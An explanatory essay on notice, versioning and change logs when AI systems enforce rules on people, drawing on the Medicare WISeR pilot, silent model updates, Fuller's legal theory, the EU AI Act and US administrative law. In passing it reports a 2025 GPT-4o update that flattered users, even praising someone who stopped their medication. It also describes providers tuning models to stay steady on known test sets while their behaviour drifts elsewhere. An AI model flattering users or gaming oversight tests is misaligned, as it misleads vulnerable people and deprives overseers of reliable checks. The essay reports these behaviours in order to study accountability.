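# Notice, versioning and change logs for rules that AI systems enforce on people

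## How AI systems enforce rules, and why people need notice

Many organisations now use AI systems to apply rules to people, for example to screen benefit claims, remove posts, close accounts and turn down requests. The rules change often, sometimes through a new published text and sometimes only through a new model, a reworded prompt or a different cut-off score. Notice means telling people about a rule, or a change to one, early enough and in enough detail for them to act on it. Versioning means labelling a rule or system each time it changes, so that anyone can later tell which version applied on a given day.

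Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington State, saw his neurosurgeon in February 2026 about severe back pain. The recommended treatment was an epidural steroid injection, which Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, had covered for him before without much delay. His claim was refused on 4 March. His doctor appealed, and approval arrived on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. Edgerly had meanwhile cancelled an anniversary cruise and tried and failed to pay for the injection himself. The account comes from *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the programme behind the refusal. It leaves out the reason for the refusal and the part software played in it.

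On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-state pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). For 13 kinds of treatment, doctors now either ask for approval beforehand or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private technology companies use AI to help review these requests and claims, and a human clinician has to look at every refusal.

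CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, six months before prior authorization began. In it, CMS promised web postings, answers to common questions and open forums. The notice still did not reach everyone. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an epidural. He was already on one of those trips when he learned that he needed approval, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

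CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that Medicare's coverage policy has not changed. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed the model's announcement as a rule in a May 2026 decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*. It reasoned that the new checks could affect which claims Medicare pays, and therefore the rights of patients and doctors. Both positions make sense because an enforced rule consists of both the written policy and the checks used to apply it.

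### Three places where a rule lives

How an AI system enforces a rule depends on the rule text, the operating settings and the model's trained behaviour. Rule text is the published words that say what people may do, must do or are entitled to. Medicare's criteria for an epidural are rule text, and CMS did not change them, though the WISeR announcement added rule text about procedure. Operating settings are the prompts, classifiers, thresholds, routing and tools through which a system applies the text. A prompt is a standing instruction to a model, a classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, and routing determines which model or reviewer gets a case. Tahir reports that executives at some WISeR contractors said they were still adding features to their products in the spring, months after the official start. Trained behaviour is what a model does because of its training, whether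 or not any text describes it.

Each can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a platform bans harassment. Its classifier scores every post between 0 and 1, and the system removes any post that scores above 0.9, so a sarcastic post that scores 0.8 stays up.

- The platform lowers the threshold to 0.7. The post comes down, though the ban and the classifier are the same as yesterday.
- The platform keeps the threshold at 0.9 and installs a newly trained classifier, which scores the same post at 0.95. The post comes down again, and this time nobody touched the text or the settings around the model.
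- The platform rewrites the ban to cover mockery of public figures, and leaves classifier and threshold alone. Posts that mock politicians stay up, whatever the new text says, until somebody adjusts the system to match.

The person who wrote the post cannot tell the first two cases apart, because in both they see only that the result changed while the rule text did not. The distinction between cases is a little less clear in systems built on language models, where a company can paste its rule text straight into the prompt, so that one edit changes both the text and the settings. Even then, the model may keep applying habits from its training that the new text was supposed to override.

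Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed AI in a similar way. Their "model layer" covers new weights, the numbers that training produces, and so corresponds to trained behaviour. Their "system layer" covers prompts, classifiers, routing and the like. They add a "surface layer" for differences between, say, a company's chatbot and the version it sells to developers. A silent update, in their definition, is a change that materially affects the behaviour users meet and that the company does not publicly disclose. A classifier change can qualify even if the model's weights stay exactly as they were. They also observe that current governance frameworks mostly look at the model layer, while many changes happen in the system around it. (Which changes are big enough to call for notice is a separate problem.)

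### Provider, deployer and affected person

Notice of a change also has to reach the people it affects, who are often two or three steps away from whoever changed the system. A provider is an organisation that trains a model and serves it to others. A deployer uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people. An affected person is anyone to whom the system applies a rule, including people who never use it. One company can be both provider and deployer, as when an AI company's own chatbot refuses a user's request.

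OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, and it advised developers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work. This is pretty good notice to a deployer. Suppose an insurer had used GPT-6 Luna during those three days to assess photographs of damaged cars. The insurer could run the photographs again. But a customer whose claim it had turned down on 23 September would have no reason to read a changelog for software developers and would probably not know which model the insurer used, so they would depend on the insurer to tell them about the bug.

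The same gap can occur when no AI company is involved. Under WISeR, the contractor sends its decision to whoever filed the request, usually the clinic. CMS makes the physician responsible for telling the patient before treatment that Medicare is unlikely to pay, so the patient's notice usually depends on the clinic receiving the decision and the physician passing it on.

The model name that a deployer writes into its software affects whether the system changes automatically. OpenAI's changelog lists an image model under two names, gpt-image-2 and gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. The longer name is a snapshot, which is meant to always denote the same model version. The shorter one is an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. A deployer that uses the alias automatically gets both improvements and changes in behaviour. OpenAI pointed another alias, chat-latest, at a new model on 6 August,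 7 October and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for products in regular use.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several different models since May 2024. Its changelog recorded at least one of these changes, so a careful developer could have known about it. But the name didn't show that the model had changed, and only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish a central list of which snapshot each alias refers to.

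Using the snapshot helps only partly, because it fixes only the model. On 20 August OpenAI added transparent backgrounds to its image service under both names, so the dated version could do something in late August that it could not do in April. That change was harmless and OpenAI announced it, but a new filter or routing policy could alter results under a dated name just as easily.

### Fuller's argument for notice

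The best-known argument that rule-makers owe people notice comes from a story in Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964). King Rex begins his reign by repealing all existing law. Unable to write general rules, he decides disputes one at a time, but nobody can see a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code and keeps it secret. When his subjects object, he offers to decide each year's disputes at the start of the next and give full reasons, but they want to know the rules beforehand. He finally publishes the code, and nobody can understand it. A clearer version contradicts itself, and the next requires things people cannot do. By the time he has fixed these problems, the code is out of date, and he starts amending it daily. When the amendments become less frequent, his own rulings as judge bear no relation to the code.

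Fuller draws a requirement from each failure. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials should follow them as declared. He argues that a system that completely fails any one of these eight requirements does not deserve to be called a legal system. Four of the eight bear directly on notice.

Fuller knew that most people never read the law, but thought it was still worth publishing. Even if only one person in a hundred looks a rule up, that person is entitled to find it, and nobody can know in advance who it will be. Many others follow the example of people who know the rules better. A Medicare patient could expect to hear of WISeR in roughly this way, through a clinic that had read the announcement. Fuller added that people cannot criticise a rule they cannot see, and that officials who apply secret rules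 can ignore them without anyone noticing.

WISeR handles retroactivity well. CMS began taking requests on 5 January but applied the new checks only to treatment given from 15 January, explaining that this left time for processing and scheduling. Retroactivity can be harder to judge on platforms. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, says that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September 2026 and that Meta told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules". Because she did not know which rule Meta meant, she could not tell whether it had existed when she posted the content at issue. A platform that runs a new classifier over old posts applies a new standard to past conduct, even if the text of the rule has not changed.

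Constancy is the requirement that AI systems have the most trouble meeting. Fuller thought retroactive laws and laws that change too often were closely related, since both upset plans that people made in reliance on the old rule. But constancy can conflict with other requirements. When a provider repairs a model that misreads images, it brings decisions closer to the declared rule but also adds another change. It would make no sense to ask the provider to leave the fault in place, but people can reasonably ask to be told about the repair.

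The last requirement is that official action match the declared rule, and Rex fails it as a judge. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness. The WISeR reviewer still refused the spinal procedure, citing numbness. Doctors suspect AI errors in such cases, though the head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any. A tired human reviewer could make the same mistake. The cause makes little difference to the patient, because either way the published criteria did not produce the result. An organisation risks this kind of mismatch every time it changes its model or operating settings without changing the text of the rule.

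Fuller's theory has always had opponents, and *Declaring Law* (2025), a law review article, still calls it controversial. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the eight requirements describe efficient rule-making and have no moral force of their own, just as a poisoner's principles of good technique have none. If notice is only a tool for getting people to comply, a company that wants certain posts gone has no reason to give notice, because it can delete them without telling anyone. Fuller's answer rests on reciprocity. The ruler asks people to follow the announced rules and in return undertakes to judge them by those rules. When someone follows the published text and is still penalized under an unannounced threshold, the ruler has broken that undertaking.

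Fuller defined law broadly enough to include the rules of clubs and universities, so applying his theory to insurers' software and social media is less of a stretch than it may seem. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from what makes people accept power as rightful. He argues that AI systems already govern, since they rank speech, filter applicants and triage claims, and that accuracy alone will not make people accept them. He wants public rulebooks, statements of reasons and stable change logs, which are dated public lists of what changed, when each change took effect and why. He also concedes that borrowing a court's procedures does not give a private company a court's authority. Notice makes a company's power easier to see and challenge, but it does not settle whether the company should have that power.

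### Three uses of notice

People use notice to adjust their behavior, to contest decisions, and to let outsiders hold the rule-maker to account. An announcement that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for the others.

Before he drove to the clinic, Curry needed to know only that his injection would require approval from 15 January and that the clinic had to request it. He did not need to know the name of the contractor or the model. Since he goes every quarter, a sentence at his previous appointment would have been enough. Lead time matters most for this use, and the right amount depends on how far ahead people commit themselves. Three days would be enough for someone about to write a post but too late to help someone who has already booked surgery.

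To contest a decision, a person needs to know which rule, and which version of it, the decision-maker applied in their case, what facts it relied on, and how to object. They need this information when they are refused and for as long as an appeal stays open. Ault got none of it, and within minutes of appealing she learned that her case was closed. Webb was at least given a reason, so he could show it was wrong by pointing to the four places in the file that contradicted it.

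Some WISeR patients and doctors did get blank letters, or none. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warnings that CMS sent to its contractors in early 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though the limit was three. CMS learned in late February that the Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no letters, and in March it complained that Virtix Health had sent blank or incomplete ones in Washington, Edgerly's state. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. That may be true, but patients and doctors still could not appeal decisions they had not received.

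Outsiders need information about the system as a whole: how often it refuses requests, who built it, what changed from month to month, and who profits. WISeR contractors earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. That may be the most important fact for a legislator deciding whether to fund the programme, but Curry could do nothing with it on the road to Oklahoma City, and it would not have helped Edgerly show that he needed an injection.

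Some of this information is due before a change takes effect. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the WISeR announcement to Congress first. The rest accumulates afterwards and is useful only if somebody keeps and releases it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records on WISeR, and Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, announced the release of about 1,000 pages that September. The warnings to contractors became public on 27 October, more than seven months after CMS had written to Virtix. The Senate had already voted in July, 50 to 46, against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme.

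## Deciding which changes need notice

An organisation may alter an AI system every week, and if it announced every edit, people would soon stop reading the notices. Researchers and regulators have come up with several ways to decide which changes to announce, and these can lead to very different decisions about the same change.

Suppose 10,000 people each file one claim with a city benefits office every month. A language model, following a prompt, reads each claim and its supporting documents and gives the claim a risk score. Claims that score above a cut-off go to an investigator, and the office pays nothing until the investigator has finished. The system flags 4% of claims, which is 400 people a month. Then the vendor retrains the model on recent fraud cases and installs the new version. The prompt, the cut-off and the published rules on who can get benefits stay the same, but the system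 now flags 6% of claims, so 600 people a month have to wait.

### Text, legal effect, outcomes and components

The easiest test is whether the rule text changed. Anyone can apply it by comparing two versions of a page, without arguing about which changes are important. But under this test the office would announce nothing here, because the published text is the same, and it would have to announce a corrected spelling mistake on its website.

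Lawyers would rather ask whether the change alters anyone's rights or duties. US law on public agencies has its own version of this test, which separates rules that create obligations from statements that merely interpret them. The office could say the change alters neither rights nor duties, since everyone who was entitled to benefits last month still is. A claimant who has fallen behind on rent while waiting might disagree. GAO took a position close to the claimant's when it classed the WISeR announcement as a rule. Testing for legal effect avoids relying on the wording, but competent lawyers can reach opposite answers, and few offices will ask for a legal opinion before every software release.

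An outcome test compares results. For example, the office might give notice whenever the number of flagged claims changes by more than a tenth. The update easily meets that test, because it puts 50% more people under investigation. The same rise is only two percentage points, so the office has to specify which figure its threshold uses. If it relies on monthly totals, a tenth is about as low as the threshold can go. Chance alone will often move a count of 400 by 20 and occasionally by 40, even when the system has not changed.

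Totals can also be misleading. A new fraud scheme might raise the total without any change to the system, and a new model might flag 400 different people without changing the total. The office can avoid both problems by running the old and new versions on the same month of claims. It might find that the new version drops 50 of the original 400 people and adds 250 others, so the update affects 300 people even though the total rises by only 200. The office would also learn this before switching. If it waited for the first month's real total, 600 people would already have had their payments held up.

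The broadest test is whether any component of the system has changed, such as the model, the prompt or the cut-off. Software teams usually record these changes anyway, and there is little room to dispute whether one occurred. The test would require notice for the update, but also for a great many changes that affect no one.

A system's change log can miss changes that affect how well the system works. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses the risk score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward alarm may now work less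 well, because its vendor tested it on the old scores, but the alarm's own change log would not show the recalibration.

A change in staffing can matter as much as a change in software. CERRE lists changes to human oversight among those that can alter a system's risks. If the benefits office halved its team of investigators, flagged claimants would wait much longer, even though no component of the system had changed.

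### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall combine the outcome and component tests, and attach a different duty to each kind of change. They complain that legal terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely have clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models give an indicative threshold, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training. Editing a prompt involves no training, so it would never reach the threshold however much it changed the results.

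They propose three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's score on a set of benchmarks shifts beyond a set threshold, when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or when it gains a dangerous ability that it did not have before. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full. Regulators may also need to reconsider who counts as its provider under EU law.
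- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold. Examples are a shift in the overall pattern of its answers, or a change in how reliably it follows a required format. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing, the tools or the amount of computation allowed for each answer. The provider must log the change publicly within a fixed period.

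One change can set off more than one trigger. For the benefits office, a prompt edit or a new cut-off would count as a component change. The component trigger covers the parts around the model rather than the model itself, so whether the retrained model counts would depend on the drift test. If it did count, the vendor would have to revise its documentation. A full re-evaluation seems unlikely, since flagging more claims is hardly a new capability.

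That is a fairly modest result for a change that delays payments to 200 more people a month. The proposal is aimed at companies that serve models to others and the regulators and researchers who check on them. A claimant would benefit only if someone at the office read the vendor's documents and told the claimant about the change.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They also warn that a provider that knows the test set can game it by tuning its model to stay steady on those questions while its behaviour drifts elsewhere. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. It can happen without any dishonesty. If the benefits vendor checks every new version against the same 1,000 old claims and keeps adjusting until the flagged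 share is 4%, it may end up with a model that flags 4% of those claims and 6% of new ones.

They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders run private ones, though they expect some gaming to continue. Many providers' terms restrict benchmarking, which makes outside testing harder, so they also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider.

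### Changes planned in advance

How the EU's AI Act treats a change depends largely on whether the provider planned it from the start. The Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of draft examples, includes a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, even though a human caseworker then takes over. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

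Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it excludes changes that the provider determined and documented in advance.

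If the vendor's original assessment covered regular retraining, the update to the benefits system is probably exempt. If it didn't, someone still has to decide whether flagging 50% more people affects compliance. CERRE considers very similar changes to a system that screens job applicants. In one, the employer retrains the model on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. In a third, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer for any of them. It notes that providers can choose strategically how much to include in the first assessment. As of June 2026, the Commission had not published its guidelines on the subject.

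The choice matters a great deal for benefits systems, because Article 43 lets the vendor carry out the assessment without an outside body. A vendor could write that it expects the flagged share to vary between 2% and 10%, then argue that almost any retraining was part of the plan. The requirements would still apply, so this wouldn't excuse a system that had become inaccurate or biased, but a regulator might hear about the problem much later.

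Responsibility can also move from the vendor to the customer. CERRE explains that a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. A city that lowered the cut-off itself might therefore have to carry out the new assessment, and the vendor would have to supply documentation and explain known weaknesses.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for benefits systems, and for others that the Act lists by their use, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs its benefits system before 2 December 2027 could therefore delay compliance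 until August 2030 by avoiding significant design changes, which gives it a reason to describe every change as minor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also allows planned changes, but it reviews the plan first. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make to an AI-enabled medical device, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, suggests in its summary of an earlier version of the guidance, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), that this may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

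Both systems cover when a regulator or provider must review a product again, not when to tell the people it affects, but a benefits office could borrow the idea. It might publish a plan that allows bug fixes and quarterly retraining, as long as the system flags between 3% and 5% of claims in a test on the previous month's data. Claimants would then know roughly what to expect, and a change that raised the share to 6% would require fresh notice. The EU's approach shows fairly clearly why somebody other than the vendor should probably approve the range.

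### Sorting updates by type

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes sorting updates by type. The article gives its authors' views, not those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It recommends a full risk assessment when an update expands what a model can do, adds a feature or brings the model to a new platform. Its examples include web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. Small performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage updates that improve safety.

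The proposal rests on a study of 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. In that study, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% includes any update that could raise risk, for instance by adding features, whether or not it caused damage. The study couldn't count changes that the companies left out of their changelogs.

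Proportionality is sensible, but an update's type is often a poor guide to its effects. The article opens with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, even praising someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. Before release, the update could easily have passed for a small improvement, but OpenAI later withdrew it. The article acknowledges that classifying changes correctly is difficult, and calls for clear thresholds and monitoring after release.

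Encouraging safety updates raises a further problem. The benefits vendor trained its new model to catch more fraud, which is a safety improvement from the office's point of view, but the change also left 200 more people a month waiting for their money. Anyone deciding which changes need notice should give more attention to updates that make a system stricter, even if they are a good idea overall.

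### Whether a new model amounts to a new rule

The office might object that it has not changed any rule. A rule is something people can read and follow, whereas a model's trained behaviour is just how it assesses claims. Offices don't announce that they have hired a stricter caseworker, so they shouldn't have to announce a stricter model. The office might add that being flagged isn't a punishment, that an honest claimant will get the money eventually, and that an announcement might help fraudsters.

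A new model that flags almost exactly the same people as the old one shouldn't need more than a line in a log. If the office had to write to every claimant whenever a vendor improved its software, the important letters would get lost among the others.

But the comparison with a caseworker is weak, because one strict caseworker handles only a small part of the 10,000 claims, and her colleagues will differ from her. The model handles all of them, so when it becomes stricter, every claimant faces the stricter standard on the same day. The office could also have found this out beforehand by running the new version on last month's claims. A standard that applies to everybody and has predictable results works much like a rule, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the city replaced all its caseworkers overnight with people trained to be more suspicious, claimants would reasonably expect to be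 told.

The point about punishment is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a two-month delay in payment can do lasting harm to someone with no savings, even if the full amount eventually arrives. The Commission's reasoning about delay and suspension suggests that it sees flagging similarly.

It is harder to decide what the office could usefully say. If the new model flags more people who changed address recently, the office can tell claimants to send proof of address. If nobody can describe what the extra 200 people have in common, notice would do little to help people adjust. The office could still tell them when checks became stricter, how long an investigation usually takes and how to challenge it. Journalists and councillors would also learn that investigations had risen by half. The office could say all of this without revealing the cut-off score or the signs of fraud that the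 model uses.

### Five changes compared

The update is a fairly easy case because so many more people are affected. Here are four other changes that the office or its vendor might make, each starting from the original 400 flagged claims a month:

- Typo fix: the office corrects a misspelt word in its published eligibility rules.
- Bug fix: the system has been misreading some handwritten incomes and wrongly flagging 30 people a month. The vendor repairs it, and the total falls to 370.
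- Prompt edit: the office adds a sentence telling the model to treat a missing payslip as a warning sign. The total rises to 430, and most of the extra people are paid in cash.
- Model replacement: the vendor switches to a newer language model with more capabilities. The total stays at 400, but 150 of the people are different.

The table applies each test to all five changes. The row on the published plan uses the range of 3% to 5% suggested above.

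| Test | Update, 400 to 600 | Typo fix | Bug fix | Prompt edit | Model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rule text changed? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has the legal effect changed? | Arguable | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Has the total moved by more than a tenth? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Has any component changed? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which of the three triggers apply? | Probably drift | None | Probably component | Component, perhaps drift | Probably drift, perhaps capability |
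| Is it a substantial modification in the EU? | Possibly, if unplanned | No | Unlikely | Possibly, if unplanned | Possibly, if unplanned |
| Is it outside the published plan? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What assessment would its type call for? | Simple or none | None | Simple or none | Simple or none | Full |

The extra 30 people from the prompt edit are too few to stand out in the monthly totals, but the edit is very close to a new written rule. The office could state it in one sentence, and a claimant who knew about it could attach a payslip or a letter from an employer. Claimants would probably get more practical use from that notice than from one about the much larger update. So the office should ask whether people could act on the information, as well as how many are affected.

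The model replacement does not change the monthly total, so the office would need to run both versions on the same claims to discover that 150 people a month now face an investigation they would otherwise have avoided. It should also check who these people are, because if most of them live in one district or share a first language, that matters more than the total.

Typo fixes rarely need notice. But if the office has also pasted the corrected text into the model's prompt, it has changed a component too, and it should test the new prompt before assuming that nothing else will change.

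The bug fix needs a different kind of notice. Future claimants don't have to do anything about it, since the system will stop making the mistake. But if the fault lasted six months, it sent 180 people to an investigator for no good reason, and some of them may have given up on their claims. The tests in the table cover only whether a change will make a difference from now on, but the office also needs to find those 180 people, tell them what went wrong and offer to look at their claims again.

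## Notice and comment when a public agency changes a rule

A US federal agency must often give notice when it changes a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how agencies make rules, and a court can cancel a rule if the agency skipped a step. In the usual procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones before the rule becomes final.

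The APA covers only federal agencies. States have their own versions, but most don't cover cities, so the city benefits office described earlier might not have to give its claimants notice or a chance to comment. Suppose instead that a federal agency runs the same system, with the same 10,000 claims a month.

### From proposal to effective date

The agency wants to treat a missing payslip as a warning sign of fraud, and it decides to write this into its regulations instead of only adding a line to the prompt.

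A federal agency that wants to change a rule first publishes a notice in the Federal Register. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016), the notice must refer to the legal authority for the rule and either give the rule's terms or describe the issues involved. Anyone can then send written comments. For example, a group that represents domestic workers might write that many of its members work for cash and never get a payslip. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets no minimum period for comments, though agencies often allow 30 or 60 days.

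The agency must consider the comments it receives. Courts also require it to answer the significant ones, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right. It doesn't have to answer a letter that only condemns the proposal, but it must answer the point about cash workers. It might agree to accept a letter from an employer, or keep the proposal unchanged and explain why.

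If the agency changes the rule after proposing it, the final rule must still be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people who read the proposal could have seen the change coming. Under that test, the agency could decide to accept employers' letters, but it would have to ask for comments again before refusing benefits to everyone who works for cash.

The agency then publishes the final rule with what the *Administrative Procedure Act*, on the National Archives website, calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A federal appeals court has held, in an opinion on the legal database Justia, that the 30 days run from publication of the final rule, not the proposal. Claimants therefore normally have at least 30 days to collect their letters after the agency publishes its exact requirements.

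Some officials want AI to do much of this work. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis report that a proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, allowed about a hundredth of a second of human review per comment. They argue that an agency that simply approves a language model's replies risks breaching its duty to consider comments, and that an agency that relies on a model to write a rule would have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model. They call this analysis provisional and doubt that agencies will go as far as the proposal did.

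### Why disputes over software turn on the exemptions

The APA lets agencies skip the proposal and the comments in four situations:

- An interpretive rule states what the agency thinks an existing law or regulation means.
- A general statement of policy explains how the agency plans to use its discretion, while leaving officials free to decide otherwise.
- A procedural rule governs how the agency organises its work, such as the order in which it reads claims.
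- Good cause applies when taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An emergency might qualify, and so might a spelling correction.

Another exemption covers rules about grants, benefits and contracts. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicare, gave up this exemption in 1971 and reclaimed it in 2025. Medicare is partly protected because Congress wrote separate rules for it.

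When an agency updates its software, it rarely publishes new rule text, and it can describe almost any operating setting as exempt from notice and comment. A prompt that tells the model what counts as income looks like an interpretation. A cut-off score that sends claims to an investigator looks like an internal procedure, or a policy on how to use investigators' time. If a court accepts the description, the agency did not have to take comments, and the challenge over notice and comment fails. The two sides therefore mostly argue about what kind of rule it was, and seldom about whether the notice was adequate.

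Courts don't have to accept the agency's description of a rule. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required strong enclosures for dangerous animals, and an internal memo told inspectors that this meant a fence at least eight feet high. Hoctor, who dealt in lions, tigers and other dangerous animals, had a six-foot fence. The appeals court held that the department could not derive "eight feet" from "strong" by interpretation, so it should have taken comments on the number. The court added that some numerical rules can still be interpretive. A fraud cut-off of 0.7 is much like the eight-foot requirement, because nobody could derive that figure from the benefits law.

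The exemption for policy statements has a similar weakness, because it depends on officials being free to depart from the policy, and software that automatically holds back a payment gives them no chance to do so. The agency would have a stronger case for the exemption if an employee looked at each flagged claim first and often released the money.

### Unpublished rules and fair notice

An agency cannot keep a rule secret just because the rule is exempt from comment. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), agencies must publish their general rules in the Federal Register, including general policies and interpretations. An agency cannot use an unpublished rule, policy or interpretation of this kind to a person's disadvantage unless that person had actual and timely notice of its terms. A neighbouring provision requires agencies to disclose staff manuals and instructions that affect the public.

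It is less clear how this applies to software. A prompt that tells a model how to assess claims serves the same purpose as an instruction to staff, and it would be odd if an agency could avoid disclosure by replacing the staff with a model. But the agency could argue that a cut-off score is a technical setting, or that publishing it would help people commit fraud. Disclosure is even harder for behaviour a model learns in training, because there may be no text to publish.

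The fair notice doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and it applies even when an agency has followed the APA. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency decisions against Fox and ABC because the networks could not have known the standard when they broadcast the programmes. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated a single passing swear word. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent, then applied the new policy to awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for a few seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama. The Court did not strike down the policy, so the agency remained free to apply it to later broadcasts.

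Someone fined under a stricter, unannounced model could make much the same argument. A claimant whose payment arrives two months late would have more trouble, because courts developed the fair notice doctrine mainly for punishments. The doctrine also gives people no say in the new standard.

### What courts have done about algorithms and formulas

None of the best-known cases involves machine learning. Arkansas used an algorithm with fixed rules to decide how much home care disabled people received. The Medicare and New York disputes were about payment formulas that an accountant could have calculated by hand.

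For about 17 years, Arkansas nurses used their judgment to decide how much help each person got with tasks such as washing and eating, commonly up to 56 hours a week. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm that assigned each person to a tier with a fixed number of hours, which nurses could not adjust. People who sued alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, describes people going without food and staying in soiled clothing.

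The department gave notice in late 2015, when it published a package that renewed and combined several care programmes, but the plaintiffs said the notice left out the new way of assessing people. State law, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act*, requires 30 days' notice before an agency adopts a rule. It also bars agencies from applying unfiled rules, except to people who actually knew of them. The department argued that it had substantially complied and that the beneficiaries knew of the rule. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. It found that the plaintiffs would probably win on notice, and that money could not make up for the harm in the meantime.

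They won in May 2018. Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules for it, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Within the week, a panel of legislators approved an emergency rule that allowed the algorithm again. The department said the order had caused the emergency by leaving it with no way to assess anyone. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt.

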